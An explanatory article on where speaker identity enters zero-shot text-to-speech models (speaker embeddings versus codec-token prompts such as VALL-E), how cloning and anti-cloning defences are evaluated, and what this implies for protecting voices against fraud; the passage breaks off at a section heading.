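# Where speaker identity enters zero-shot text-to-speech models, and what that means for defences against voice cloning

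## What is zero-shot voice cloning, and where can it be defended?

Zero-shot voice cloning uses a recording only seconds long to generate speech in a person's voice, with a text-to-speech model that was not trained on that person's speech and needs no further training. A text-to-speech model takes a text and produces audio of a voice reading it. Older models offered a fixed set of voices, and adding one meant training the model further on recordings of the new speaker. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao et al., 2026), a benchmark of 18 open-source cloning systems, found that the cloned voice resembles the speaker much more closely as the recording grows from a few seconds to roughly 8 to 12, and that longer recordings add little. Most people with a voicemail greeting or a video online have published about that much audio.

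Film studios can use the technique for dubbing, and people who have lost their speech can use it to talk in their own voice. Criminals use it to impersonate people. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller with the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the instruction. The voice was an AI copy, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), and the fraudsters took €95 million. Banks and authorities later recovered roughly €53 million. Some €36 million is still missing, and the sources' round figures do not account for the remaining few million. The bank declined to comment. Reuters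 names no cloning software, so it is unclear whether the fraudsters needed seconds of the lawyer's speech or hours.

Total losses to voice cloning are much less certain than losses in individual cases. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses in AI-related complaints at $893 million, out of $20.9 billion for all reported internet crime. But that category includes fake profiles, forged identity documents and fake videos as well as cloned voices, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) explains. The closest figure for voice cloning is in CBS News' *AI scams in Georgia and South Florida*, which says victims reported losing a little over $5 million to AI-assisted distress scams, in which a caller typically poses as a relative in trouble. The Fideuram fraud alone took about twenty times that amount. The FBI thinks its AI figures are probably too low,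 since many victims never report their losses.

### One request, from clip to clone

Suppose someone wants a colleague's voice to say "I'll be twenty minutes late, start without me." He types the sentence and gives the model a reference clip, which is a recording of the target speaker. In this example, the clip is six seconds cut from a conference talk.

The clip arrives as a waveform, a list of numbers that record the air pressure at the microphone over time. At 24,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech models, a six-second clip contains 144,000 numbers. That many is unwieldy for a generator, so the software usually converts the waveform to a more compact form.

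One compact form is the spectrogram, a table with time along one side and frequency along the other, in which each cell holds the energy at one frequency in one short slice of time. In *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System*, Li, Shi et al. used 80 frequency bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds, which would turn the colleague's clip into about 600 columns. A neural audio codec is a network that compresses sound into discrete tokens and rebuilds the sound from them. It replaces each short slice with one or more codec tokens, each of which is the number of an entry in a learned codebook. An embedding reduces its input further, to a fixed-length list of numbers that a network computes so that similar inputs get similar lists. A network that does this for voices is a speaker encoder, and its output, the speaker embedding, describes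 who is speaking and ideally nothing about what the person said.

The generator takes in the typed sentence and one or more of these compact forms of the clip, and produces a new spectrogram or sequence of codec tokens. A final network turns that output into a waveform of the typed sentence spoken in the voice from the clip. The whole process may take a few seconds.

The request did not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, because the clip was an input, just like the sentence. The model therefore holds no file of the colleague's voice that he could ask anyone to delete.

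Speaker identity can reach the generator by two routes. On the embedding route, the system reduces the clip to a speaker embedding, a short summary of the voice, and the generator works from that. On the prompt route, the clip's own tokens or spectrogram columns stay in the model's context, the input available to it during generation, and the model continues in the same voice, much as a text model continues a paragraph in the style of its opening. Li and colleagues count both routes, and combinations of the two, among the mainstream approaches.

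The difference matters because a defence has to interfere with something specific. In *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech*, a short survey of protective methods, Pal, Juvela and colleagues call making protection carry over between architectures a "significant hurdle", since a model without an extractable speaker embedding offers no single vector to corrupt. That worry is sensible, but it is inferred from how the models are built, and only tests on particular models can show how far a given defence reaches. Jin and colleagues, whose 18 systems include several that predict codec tokens, report that anti-cloning changes to the reference clip substantially reduced cloning performance.

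### What the speaker controls, and what the developer controls

There are two places to intervene before a clone exists. The speaker can alter the recording, and the developer can alter the model. (Detectors and watermarks come later, once somebody has made the fake. Pal and colleagues think detection offers limited protection against a determined adversary, because the gap between synthetic and real speech keeps shrinking.)

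The colleague who gave the conference talk could have run the recording through a program that adds a protective perturbation, a small change meant to spoil any cloning from it, and posted only the altered file. Pal et al. sort these perturbations by their intended effect on the clone. Some are meant to make it sound like a chosen other person, some only to make it sound less like the speaker, and others to make the speech sound bad or the words hard to follow.

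The speaker can't control what happens to a recording after uploading it. A platform may compress or resample the file. The cloner may run a cleaning tool over it, either to remove ordinary noise or to strip out the perturbation deliberately. Jin and colleagues test this second case with DEMUCS, a widely used program for removing background noise, so the cloner needs no special skill. Older recordings that the speaker posted without protection are also still online, and the cloner needs only one of them.

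The defender may not know which model the cloner will use. Researchers describe the defender's knowledge of that model as white-box (full access to its internals), grey-box (partial) or black-box (none). For somebody posting a podcast, black-box is the realistic case. The usual workaround is to optimise the perturbation against a surrogate, a model the defender does have, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also affects models it was not optimised against. Some methods use several speaker encoders at once as surrogates, on the assumption, stated explicitly by Pal and colleagues, that different encoders learn to represent speakers in similar ways. This assumption seems safer between two speaker encoders than between a speaker encoder and a model that has none. The cloner can also wait for a newer model, while the perturbation in the published recording stays the same.

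The papers use "attack" and "defence" in opposite ways, although the operations they describe are nearly the same. For Pal and colleagues, the attacker is the person cloning a voice. Li and colleagues instead consider an impostor who alters a recording to make the system produce somebody else's voice, so they call the perturbation the attack and the cleaning step the defence.

The developer has one advantage, which is that defences in the model or the service don't require changes to recordings, so they would cover old, unprotected recordings as well as new ones. The developer can attempt speaker unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer reproduces a named person's voice, even when given a clip of it. Alternatively, the developer can compare each incoming clip with a list of protected voices and refuse the request if it matches. Both approaches require the developer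 to know whom to protect, so people would probably have to submit a sample of their voice, which some of those most worried about cloning may not want to do.

How long this control lasts depends on where the model runs. If it runs only on the developer's servers, every request goes through the developer. Once the weights are public, anyone with a copy can keep using the version from before the unlearning, delete the check, or train the voice back in. All 18 systems in the benchmark by Jin and colleagues are open source. A cloner turned away by one service can also try another, which the first service's developer doesn't control.

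### How researchers score a defence

Three measures recur in this literature. SIM, short for speaker similarity, is the cosine between the speaker embeddings of the cloned and the real speech. The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers *a* and *b* measures how nearly they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

SIM is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, a toy speaker encoder might output two numbers per recording, where real ones output hundreds. If the colleague's real speech gives (3, 4) and the clone gives (4, 3), multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so SIM is 24/(5×5), or 0.96. If a clone from a protected clip gives (5, 0) instead,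 the sum is 15 and SIM falls to 15/25, or 0.60. A defender wants a low SIM, although papers about building cloning systems treat a high one as success.

WER, or word error rate, is the number of words that a speech recogniser substitutes, drops or adds when transcribing the cloned speech, divided by the number of words in the intended text. The colleague's sentence has eight words, so if the recogniser returns "twelve" for "twenty" and loses the final "me", WER is 2/8, or 25%. A perturbation can leave the voice recognisable but make the words unintelligible, and such a clone is of little use to a scammer. But cloning systems also get words wrong without any defence. Jin and colleagues found that irregularly formatted text alone raised WER for most of their models, so the WER of a protected clip should be compared with that of an unprotected one.

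Unlike SIM and WER, PESQ compares the protected recording with the original. It estimates how listeners would rate the quality, on a scale from about −0.5 to 4.5, and so indicates how audible the perturbation is. Without such a check, a defender could score well on SIM and WER by drowning the speech in noise. For a related reason, Jin and colleagues include plain random noise among their perturbations, as a baseline that a carefully optimised one should beat. PESQ comes from telephone engineering and involves no actual listeners, so small differences in it deserve little weight.

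SIM is the easiest measure to misread, because its values can't be compared across papers. Different speaker encoders give different values for the same pair of recordings, and the values also vary with the test data. Results from Li and colleagues show this within a single paper. They tested two systems, both with a speaker encoder. One uses VITS, an established text-to-speech design, and the other uses LauraGPT, a language model that here predicts codec tokens. They perturbed clips with full knowledge of each speaker encoder and cloned voices from them. They then repeated the cloning after a cleaning step that adds noise to the clip and removes the noise and perturbation together.

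| SIM of the clone | VITS system | LauraGPT system |
|---|---|---|
| Clean clip, compared with the speaker | 0.370 | 0.568 |
| Clean clip, compared with a different person | −0.001 | 0.190 |
| Perturbed clip, compared with the speaker | 0.023 | 0.201 |
| Perturbed and cleaned clip, compared with the speaker | 0.154 | 0.411 |

LauraGPT scores much higher in the top row, but its clones also score 0.190 against people they are not supposed to resemble. With each system's background score subtracted, the two are almost level, at 0.371 and 0.378. The systems differ in speaker encoder, training data and generator, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the gap comes from cloning ability and how much from how similarity is measured. The background scores suggest that measurement accounts for a good deal of it.

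SIM scores for protected voices can also be interpreted only alongside the same paper's scores for an undefended clone and for a stranger. After perturbation, clones had a SIM of 0.201 on one system and 0.023 on the other, but each score is within about 0.02 of a stranger's on the same system, so both perturbations removed nearly all the resemblance. Cleaning then restored a little over a third of what the VITS clones had lost, and more than half for LauraGPT. As a result, a clone on one system scores about 0.4 after perturbation and cleaning, roughly the same as an undefended clone on the other. Li and colleagues did not design their perturbations to survive cleaning, so other methods may hold up better.

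## How does a model with a speaker encoder take in a voice?

A speaker encoder is a network that computes a vector for a person's voice from a recording. Early multi-speaker text-to-speech models instead learned one vector for each person in their training data and looked it up in a table to speak in that person's voice.

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the system that most clearly set the pattern for models with a speaker encoder. Other groups had already predicted speaker vectors from audio, but Jia and colleagues used a network trained for a different task, speaker verification, which means checking whether two recordings come from the same person. Their system has three separately trained networks: the speaker encoder, a synthesiser that turns the text and the encoder's embedding into a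 spectrogram, and a vocoder that turns the spectrogram into a waveform.

### From six seconds of speech to 256 numbers

The encoder follows a design from *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2017). It reads a spectrogram with 40 frequency bands, so the 600 columns of the colleague's clip hold 24,000 numbers. The software cuts these columns into 14 windows of 800 milliseconds, each overlapping the previous one by half.

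A recurrent network reads each window's columns in order, updating an internal state at each one. The encoder keeps only the output at the last column, by which point the state can reflect the whole window. This output is a vector of 256 numbers, which the encoder scales to length 1. It then averages the vectors from all 14 windows and scales the result to length 1 again. A clip ten times as long would also produce 256 numbers.

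Researchers call the step from many columns to one vector pooling, and encoders differ in how they do it. The newer encoders that Li and colleagues perturbed take the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the whole clip. *Attention pooling*, the method in *End-to-End Trainable Self-Attentive Shallow Network for Text-Independent Speaker Verification* (2020), lets the network learn how much weight each slice should get. Whatever the method, the vector that comes out has no time axis. (Some encoders put out several vectors, which preserves more of the clip.)

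### Why verification training favours voice over words

Jia and colleagues trained their encoder with the loss that Wan and colleagues had proposed. A loss is a number that training reduces. At each training step, Wan and colleagues took 10 utterances from each of 64 speakers and computed an embedding for each of the 640 utterances. They averaged each speaker's embeddings into a centre and compared every embedding with all 64 centres.

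Let $e_{ji}$ be the embedding of utterance $i$ by speaker $j$, and let $c_k$ be the centre for speaker $k$. The similarity score and the loss for one utterance are

$$S_{ji,k}=w\cos(e_{ji},c_k)+b$$

$$L(e_{ji})=-S_{ji,j}+\log\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(S_{ji,k})$$

where $N$ is the number of speakers, and $w$ (always positive) and $b$ are numbers that the network learns. The loss is small when an embedding is much closer to its own speaker's centre than to anybody else's. When computing the centre for the utterance's own speaker, Wan and colleagues leave that utterance out, since it would otherwise count partly as a match for itself.

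For example, suppose there are two speakers and $w$ is 10, the starting value that Wan and colleagues recommend. If an embedding has a cosine of 0.9 with its own speaker's centre and 0.3 with the other's, the loss is log(1 + e⁻⁶), or about 0.002. If the embedding depended on the words spoken, and the other speaker said something similar, the cosines might become 0.5 and 0.6, and the loss would rise to log(1 + e¹), or about 1.3.

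This training discourages the encoder from representing words, because a speaker's ten utterances contain different words. An embedding that varied with the words would scatter one person's vectors and sometimes move them towards another speaker's centre. Pitch range and vocal tract resonances change much less between one person's utterances, and they differ between people. The loss uses only speaker labels, so the training recordings don't need transcripts.

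But the training loss penalises word information only where it makes speakers harder to tell apart, so some can remain in the embedding. Researchers test for this by training a small classifier to predict a property of a recording from its embedding alone. In *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks* (2022), such classifiers identified words with high accuracy for every encoder tested, and the recording session with 86% accuracy for the best encoder. Embeddings may also lose information about the speaker. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that in initial experiments with StyleTTS 2, a system described below, the generated speech tended to lack the target speaker's accent.

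Recording conditions can survive for a different reason. If most of a speaker's training utterances come from one phone, the sound of that phone helps the encoder recognise the speaker. *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (2025) tested three kinds of embedding on recordings from six handsets, and with all three a classifier picked the right handset far more often than chance. Duration was harder to recover from the kind that averages over time. So although the encoder is trained to describe who is speaking, its vector also contains some other information.

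### Three ways to feed the vector to a generator

Jia and colleagues used the simplest method, concatenation, which means attaching one list of numbers to the end of another. Their synthesiser converts the text to phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and computes a vector for each position in that sequence. It then attaches the same 256-number speaker embedding to every vector, so the description of the voice is available throughout the sentence. The vocoder doesn't receive the embedding, because the spectrogram already contains the voice.

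To train the synthesiser, Jia and colleagues froze the encoder and computed each embedding from the same recording that the synthesiser had to reproduce. Training therefore pushed the synthesiser to use anything in the embedding that helped to predict that recording, including its intonation. In informal listening, they found that clones sometimes mimicked the intonation of the reference clip. They suggested computing each embedding from a different recording by the same speaker.

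A second method uses normalisation layers. Li, Han and colleagues, in *StyleTTS 2*, a system they presented in 2023, compute a "style vector" from the clip and use it to rescale the generator's internal signals. Take one such signal, $h$, which has a value at each moment of the sentence. The layer subtracts its mean $\mu(h)$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma(h)$, and then applies a new scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ computed from the style vector $s$:

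$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(h,s)=\gamma(s)\,\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}+\beta(s)$$

The style vector sets the signal's average level and how much it varies around that level, while the signal keeps its pattern of rises and falls. Many layers apply this adjustment, so the vector influences the speech at many stages of generation.

Li, Han and colleagues trained the style encoder together with the generator to help reconstruct speech, rather than taking it from speaker verification. By style they mean everything in speech beyond its phonetic content, including speaking rate and intonation. They use one encoder for the sound of the voice and another for rhythm and intonation. To clone a voice, the model uses a separate network to sample a new style vector that suits the text, guided by the clip's style vector.

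*YourTTS* (Casanova, Weber and colleagues, 2021) took a third approach and conditioned a flow on the speaker embedding. A flow is a network in which every step can be run backwards exactly. Each step leaves half of its numbers unchanged and adjusts the other half by amounts computed from the first half and the speaker embedding. The text encoder in YourTTS gets no speaker information, so its output has to suit any speaker. The flow, run in reverse, converts that output into a representation of the sentence in a particular voice.

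YourTTS also feeds the speaker embedding to the vocoder and to the network that predicts how long each sound should last. Because the flow can run both ways, the model can also remove one speaker's voice from a recording and put in another's, keeping the words.

### What follows from having one vector

In all three systems, the clip influences the generator only through its vector or, in StyleTTS 2, its pair of vectors. If $x$ is the clip, $E$ the encoder, $t$ the text and $G$ the generator, then the cloned speech, apart from any random sampling, is

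$$y=G(t,e),\qquad e=E(x)$$

Two clips with the same embedding therefore produce the same clone, even if they sound completely different to a listener. The encoder is also differentiable, which means that software can calculate how a small change to each number in the waveform would move the embedding. By the chain rule, the effect on the clone is a product of two parts:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial G}{\partial e}\cdot\frac{\partial E}{\partial x}$$

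A defender who wants to change the speaker embedding needs the encoder but not the generator. Li and colleagues made their perturbations this way.

How easily a defender can get the encoder depends on the system. Casanova and colleagues used H/ASP, which anyone can download. Jia and colleagues trained theirs on Google's private voice-search recordings. StyleTTS 2 has its own encoders, which were not trained for speaker verification, so a perturbation aimed at a verification network may change their output less.

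Pooling also discards the order of events in the clip. The generator has no record of where the colleague paused or how he pronounced a particular word, so it can't copy those details directly. The embedding can still carry broader habits. Jia et al. found that it captured speaking rate to some extent. Their clones reproduced gender, pitch and resonances but lost finer traits such as characteristic intonation. Jia et al. also noted that a small vector limits how much the system gains from longer recordings.

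Accent is a less clear case. Jia and colleagues' clones sometimes had the wrong accent, perhaps because their encoder was trained only on North American speech. The 2024 fine-tuning paper likewise suggests that StyleTTS 2 loses accents because its training data is limited. If these explanations are right, better data could fix much of the problem without a wider vector.

Once the encoder has computed the vector, the cloner no longer needs the clip. An unofficial StyleTTS 2 package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, accepts a pre-computed style vector. A cloner who saved the colleague's vector could keep using it after the colleague took the conference talk down or replaced it with a protected copy.

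Users can also mix vectors or make them up. Li, Han and colleagues found that a weighted average of two style vectors gives a speaking style between the two, and used this to keep long passages consistent. Jia and colleagues skipped the encoder and gave the synthesiser random vectors of length 1, which produced natural-sounding speech in the voices of people who don't exist. The most similar speakers in the training data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to these voices.

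The cloner also doesn't need a transcript of the clip, because the encoder takes only audio as input. Any few seconds of the colleague's speech will do, even if the cloner doesn't understand it.

### How close the early clones came

All three groups asked listeners to rate from 1 to 5 how similar the clone sounded to the speaker. None of the speakers tested were in the generator's training data.

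| System | Test recordings | Clone | Real speech by the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2018 | VCTK | 3.28 | 4.67 |
| Jia and colleagues, 2018 | LibriSpeech | 3.03 | 4.33 |
| YourTTS, 2021 | VCTK | 4.16 | 4.19 |
| YourTTS, 2021 | LibriTTS | 4.07 | 4.22 |
| StyleTTS 2, 2023 | LibriTTS | 4.03 | 4.35 |

VCTK consists of clean recordings of people reading sentences, while LibriSpeech and LibriTTS come from audiobooks. In 2018 the clones sounded recognisably similar to the real speaker, but clearly not the same. Three years later, YourTTS was almost level with real speech on VCTK.

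The size of the vector was probably not the main obstacle in 2018. Jia and colleagues scored 4.22 for similarity with the same encoder and 256-number vector on VCTK speakers whose voices the synthesiser had trained on. The synthesiser may have memorised those voices, however, in which case the vector only had to indicate which one to use. More varied training data helped a lot. Among encoders with 256-number outputs, similarity rose from 2.43 to 3.03 as the number of training speakers increased from 2,400 to 18,000, although the recordings also came from different sources. The synthesiser also needed varied training data. After training on only 98 VCTK speakers, it scored 1.82 on LibriSpeech voices, about the same as the 1.83 listeners gave to real LibriSpeech recordings of two different people of the same gender.

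Casanova and colleagues saw a similar effect. Adding 1,151 English speakers to the training of YourTTS raised SIM on LibriTTS from 0.778 to 0.856. They also meant to reward the model during training for matching the speaker's embedding, but according to an erratum, a bug kept this reward from having any effect, so the runs labelled as using it had only been trained for longer.

A higher SIM than real speech doesn't mean that a clone sounds more like the person than real recordings do. In the VCTK results, clones scored 0.864 against the reference clip, while other real recordings of the same people scored only 0.824. Casanova and colleagues suspect that audible breathing in the real recordings lowered the second figure. To explain a similar result after training the model further on individual speakers, they suggest that it had copied the recording conditions of the samples.

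Listener scores are also hard to compare between papers. When Li, Han and colleagues tested YourTTS on LibriTTS, it scored 2.42, far below the 4.07 that its developers, Casanova and colleagues, had reported. The developers had used clips of at least five seconds, while Li, Han and colleagues used three-second clips and had listeners rate YourTTS alongside stronger systems. It's unclear how much each difference contributed.

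Li, Han and colleagues also compared StyleTTS 2 with VALL-E, which keeps the clip in its context as codec tokens. On a scale from −6 to 6, listeners preferred StyleTTS 2 by 0.67 for naturalness but VALL-E by 0.47 for similarity to the speaker. VALL-E had trained on 60,000 hours of speech and StyleTTS 2 on 245, so we can't tell how much of VALL-E's advantage in similarity came from keeping the clip. The VALL-E samples also came from its developers' demo page, because the model was not public.

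## How does a codec language model copy a voice without a speaker encoder?

VALL-E, the Microsoft model that listeners judged closer to the real speaker than StyleTTS 2, has no speaker encoder and relies only on the prompt route. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a codec language model, which generates speech by predicting codec tokens, much as a text model predicts words.

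### How a codec turns sound into tokens

VALL-E uses a neural audio codec called EnCodec. EnCodec's encoder network takes a waveform sampled 24,000 times a second and turns each frame of 320 samples into one vector, which gives 75 vectors a second. EnCodec then replaces each vector with entry numbers from codebooks. A single codebook with an entry for every sound worth distinguishing would be impossibly large, so EnCodec uses several small ones in sequence, a method called residual vector quantisation.

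Suppose a frame were a single number, 7.3, and the first codebook had the entries 0, 4, 8 and 12. The nearest entry is 8, the third, so the first token is 3. That leaves a remainder of 7.3 − 8 = −0.7. The second codebook has the entries −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The nearest to −0.7 is −0.5, the second, so the second token is 2. To rebuild the frame, the decoder looks up both entries and adds them, which gives 7.5. The second codebook has reduced the error from 0.7 to 0.2, and a third could reduce it further. With only eight entries in total, the two codebooks can represent 16 different values.

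In a real codec, the entries are vectors. *AURA* (2026) gives the general rule, which with codebooks numbered from 1 is

$$c_i=\underset{w\in C_i}{\arg\min}\;\lVert r_i-w\rVert^2,\qquad r_{i+1}=r_i-c_i,\qquad r_1=v$$

Here $v$ is the frame's vector, $C_i$ is the $i$-th codebook, $r_i$ is what remains to be coded at step $i$, and $c_i$ is the entry in $C_i$ nearest to $r_i$. The rebuilt vector is the sum of the chosen entries. VALL-E uses eight codebooks with 1,024 entries each, which allow about 10²⁴ combinations per frame.

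Three seconds of speech therefore become 225 frames and 225 × 8 = 1,800 tokens, and the colleague's six-second clip becomes 3,600. The encoder that Jia and colleagues used would reduce either clip to one vector of 256 numbers. A token takes 10 bits and a number in a vector usually takes 32, so the tokens for three seconds take up about 2.2 times as much space as the vector (18,000 bits against 8,192). More importantly, the tokens keep the order of events in the clip, and a longer clip produces more of them.

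A codec's tokens have to preserve the voice, the words and the room acoustics together because the codec, unlike a speaker encoder trained for verification, learns to reconstruct the sound.

### From clip to clone in VALL-E

A cloner gives VALL-E the clip, its transcript and the new sentence. The software converts both texts to phonemes and joins them, with the clip's transcript first. It then appends the clip's tokens from the first codebook only, which number 450 for the colleague's clip.

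The first of VALL-E's two models continues that row. At each step it computes a probability for every entry in the first codebook, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the row. It stops when it draws an end marker. Wang and colleagues write the probability of the whole new row as

$$p(c_{:,1}\mid x,\tilde c_{:,1})=\prod_{t}p(c_{t,1}\mid c_{<t,1},\tilde c_{:,1},x)$$

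where $x$ is the phonemes of both texts, $\tilde c_{:,1}$ is the clip's first-codebook tokens, and $c_{t,1}$ is the new token at frame $t$. Each new token thus depends on the text, the clip and everything generated so far.

If the new sentence lasts two seconds, the first model produces 150 tokens, one per frame. The second model then adds the tokens for the other seven codebooks. It works through one codebook at a time, predicting the tokens for all 150 frames at once and always choosing the most probable entry. Its context contains the phonemes, the clip's tokens from all eight codebooks, and the tokens already generated for the new sentence. After seven passes there are 1,200 tokens, which EnCodec's decoder turns into sound.

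Wang and colleagues generate the first codebook frame by frame because people speak at different speeds, which makes it hard to predict how long a sentence should last. The first codebook fixes the length, so the model can then fill in the remaining codebooks in parallel.

On LibriSpeech, with three-second clips, VALL-E's clones had a SIM of 0.580, compared with 0.337 for YourTTS and 0.754 for two real recordings of the same person. Listeners rated similarity at 4.38 out of 5 for VALL-E, 3.45 for YourTTS and 4.5 for real speech. As in the comparison with StyleTTS 2, VALL-E's much larger training set may explain part of its lead over YourTTS. VALL-E sometimes dropped, slurred or repeated words, and its WER was 5.9%, against 2.2% for real speech. Its successor, *VALL-E 2* (2024), was designed to decode more stably, and its developers claim it matches human recordings on LibriSpeech and VCTK.

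VALL-E's prompt grows with the clip, so longer clips should help it more than a system such as YourTTS, which reduces every clip to one vector. VALL-E did gain more on VCTK when clips grew from three seconds to ten. Its SIM rose from 0.382 to 0.484, while that of YourTTS rose from 0.357 to 0.394. However, SIM for real recordings also rose, from 0.546 to 0.620, so much of VALL-E's gain may come from SIM being measured against a longer clip.

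### Why predicting tokens teaches the model to keep a voice

Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, which they transcribed with a speech recogniser and cut into stretches of 10 to 20 seconds. The first model learned to predict each token in a stretch from the phonemes and the tokens before it. The training included no reward for sounding like a particular speaker, but one person normally reads a whole stretch, so the earlier tokens contain information about the voice that helps to predict the later ones.

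As a toy example, suppose two people each read half of the training data. When one of them says a certain vowel, it is encoded as token 12 in 80% of cases and token 40 in the rest, while for the other reader the proportions are reversed. A model that doesn't use information about the voice can do no better than give each token a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A model that infers the reader from earlier tokens can assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which lowers the average loss to about 0.50. Training therefore favours a model that infers the voice from context and keeps its predictions consistent with that voice.

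Wang and colleagues trained this first model without marking any part of a stretch of speech as the prompt. Every opening portion served as a prompt for what followed, so training covered many prompt lengths and voices. At cloning time, the reference clip takes the place of the opening portion. No token separates the clip from the new speech, which the model generates as if continuing the same recording.

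The second model was trained more explicitly to copy a voice. It learned to predict the finer codebooks of a recording while its context included a three-second clip cut at random from that recording. It still needed no speaker labels, because a clip from the same recording nearly always contains the same voice.

The same training pressure applies to anything else that stays constant through a recording. Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E produced reverberant speech when given a reverberant clip, whereas YourTTS produced clean speech. VALL-E also carried over emotions such as anger, despite having no training on emotion labels. They supported both findings with audio samples but no measurements. If both effects hold generally, the colleague's cloned voice would also sound hurried and have the echo of a conference hall.

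### Which tokens carry the voice

Wang and colleagues tested how much the prompt matters by removing it from one model at a time. When they removed the clip's tokens from only the first model, SIM fell from 0.585 to 0.236, so the finer codebooks evidently couldn't correct a voice that was wrong in the first codebook. GSLM, an older system whose tokens they say discard speaker identity, scored 0.126 in the same evaluation.

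In one VALL-E experiment, the second model was given the true first-codebook tokens of the target recording, so any loss of similarity had to come from the other seven codebooks. With the phonemes but no clip, SIM was 0.541. Adding the clip raised it to 0.732, close to the 0.754 for real speech. So the first codebook carries a good deal of the voice in VALL-E, and the others add a substantial amount. For a defender, this suggests that changing the first-codebook tokens matters most, although the experiment removed tokens and a perturbation only changes them.

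Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, tested each EnCodec codebook separately for information about the speaker. They counted how often each token occurred in a Mandarin recording, ignoring order, and trained a classifier to identify the speaker from those counts. Guessing would have been right at most 5% of the time.

| EnCodec codebook | Accuracy from this codebook alone | Accuracy from all codebooks up to this one |
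|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 67.8% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 68.8% |
| 7 | 36.0% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 36.7% | 67.0% |

The classifier identified speakers far better than chance from any single codebook, and the second and third codebooks held the most information about identity. Adding codebooks after the third did not improve the combined score. But the classifier used only token counts, so it would miss any identity information in the order of tokens or in how tokens from different codebooks combine. It also chose among speakers it had trained on, which is easier than recognising speakers it has not trained on.

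How a codec is trained affects which codebooks carry the speaker's identity. SpeechTokenizer trains its first codebook to match HuBERT, a speech model whose internal features distinguish speech sounds well, so that this codebook holds mainly the words. In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) took 720 recordings of 24 speakers, averaged each recording's codebook entries over time, and plotted the averages so that similar ones lay close together. Speakers barely separated in the first codebook, but formed clear clusters in the fourth and looser ones in the eighth. A separate estimate of how much each codebook reveals about the speaker showed the same pattern.

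Word-focused tokens can still reveal who is speaking. Zhou and colleagues also grouped HuBERT's features directly into tokens and ran the same count-based test. With 1,000 possible tokens, the classifier identified the speaker 84% to 96% of the time, depending on the layer, which is better than for any EnCodec codebook. With only 50 possible tokens, accuracy fell to between 38% and 60%. These results appear to conflict with Wang and colleagues' statement that HuBERT tokens discard speaker identity. Their evidence was GSLM's low SIM, but that score depends on GSLM's synthesiser as well as its tokens, and a classifier can detect information that a synthesiser doesn't use.

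*21Codec* (2026) shows a similar gap between the speaker information a classifier can recover from the tokens and what the decoder uses. The codec's decoder receives a speaker embedding as well as the tokens, so the tokens have to carry much less of the voice. With the embedding added, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the speaker from the tokens, among 41,481 speakers, fell from 7.36% to 5.14%, which is still thousands of times better than chance. Yet swapping in another person's embedding removed most of the original voice from the output. Its SIM with the original speaker fell to 0.283, compared with 0.191 for unrelated speakers.

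The traits that make up a voice also appear at different codebook depths. In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt speech with 17 codecs, adding one codebook at a time. At each depth, they checked whether trained classifiers gave the same results as on the original recording. They then found the depth at which agreement reached 90% of its value with all codebooks. On average, the speaker's sex needed the fewest codebooks to reach that level. Accent needed more, and age group and voice qualities such as huskiness needed the most. Accents that are less common in speech data, including Irish and South African English, needed more codebooks than common ones.

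For most codecs, Lee and colleagues' results make it unlikely that any single codebook holds the speaker's voice. However, they did not measure identity itself. They point out that a classifier could still recognise a speaker's sex from pitch in a reconstruction that no longer sounded like the same person.

In *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026) studied Qwen3-TTS, in which the main network predicts the first of 16 codebooks and a smaller module predicts the rest. They trained a sparse autoencoder to break the main network's internal signals into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They sampled 500 features from layer 19 of 28 and had Google's Gemini describe the clips that activated each one. They then tested whether each description was consistent and predicted which other clips would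 activate the feature.

Of the 92 features that passed, 72 described groups of similar voices, such as gravelly male voices or British female narrators. The typical feature responded to many speakers, which makes sense for a model that has to copy strangers. This suggests there may be no single feature for the colleague's voice that a developer could switch off. Human raters gave the descriptions only modest support, matching clips to the validated ones 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Diwan and colleagues also warn that voices may be easier for Gemini to recognise and describe than other properties, which would inflate the share of voice features.

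In Qwen3-TTS, adding a fixed push towards higher pitch at every step of generation could make the pitch keep rising as the sentence went on. This was reported as an anecdote, but it fits the way such models work. Each generated token joins the context for the next, so a change in the voice early in a sentence can influence everything after it.

### The same route without tokens

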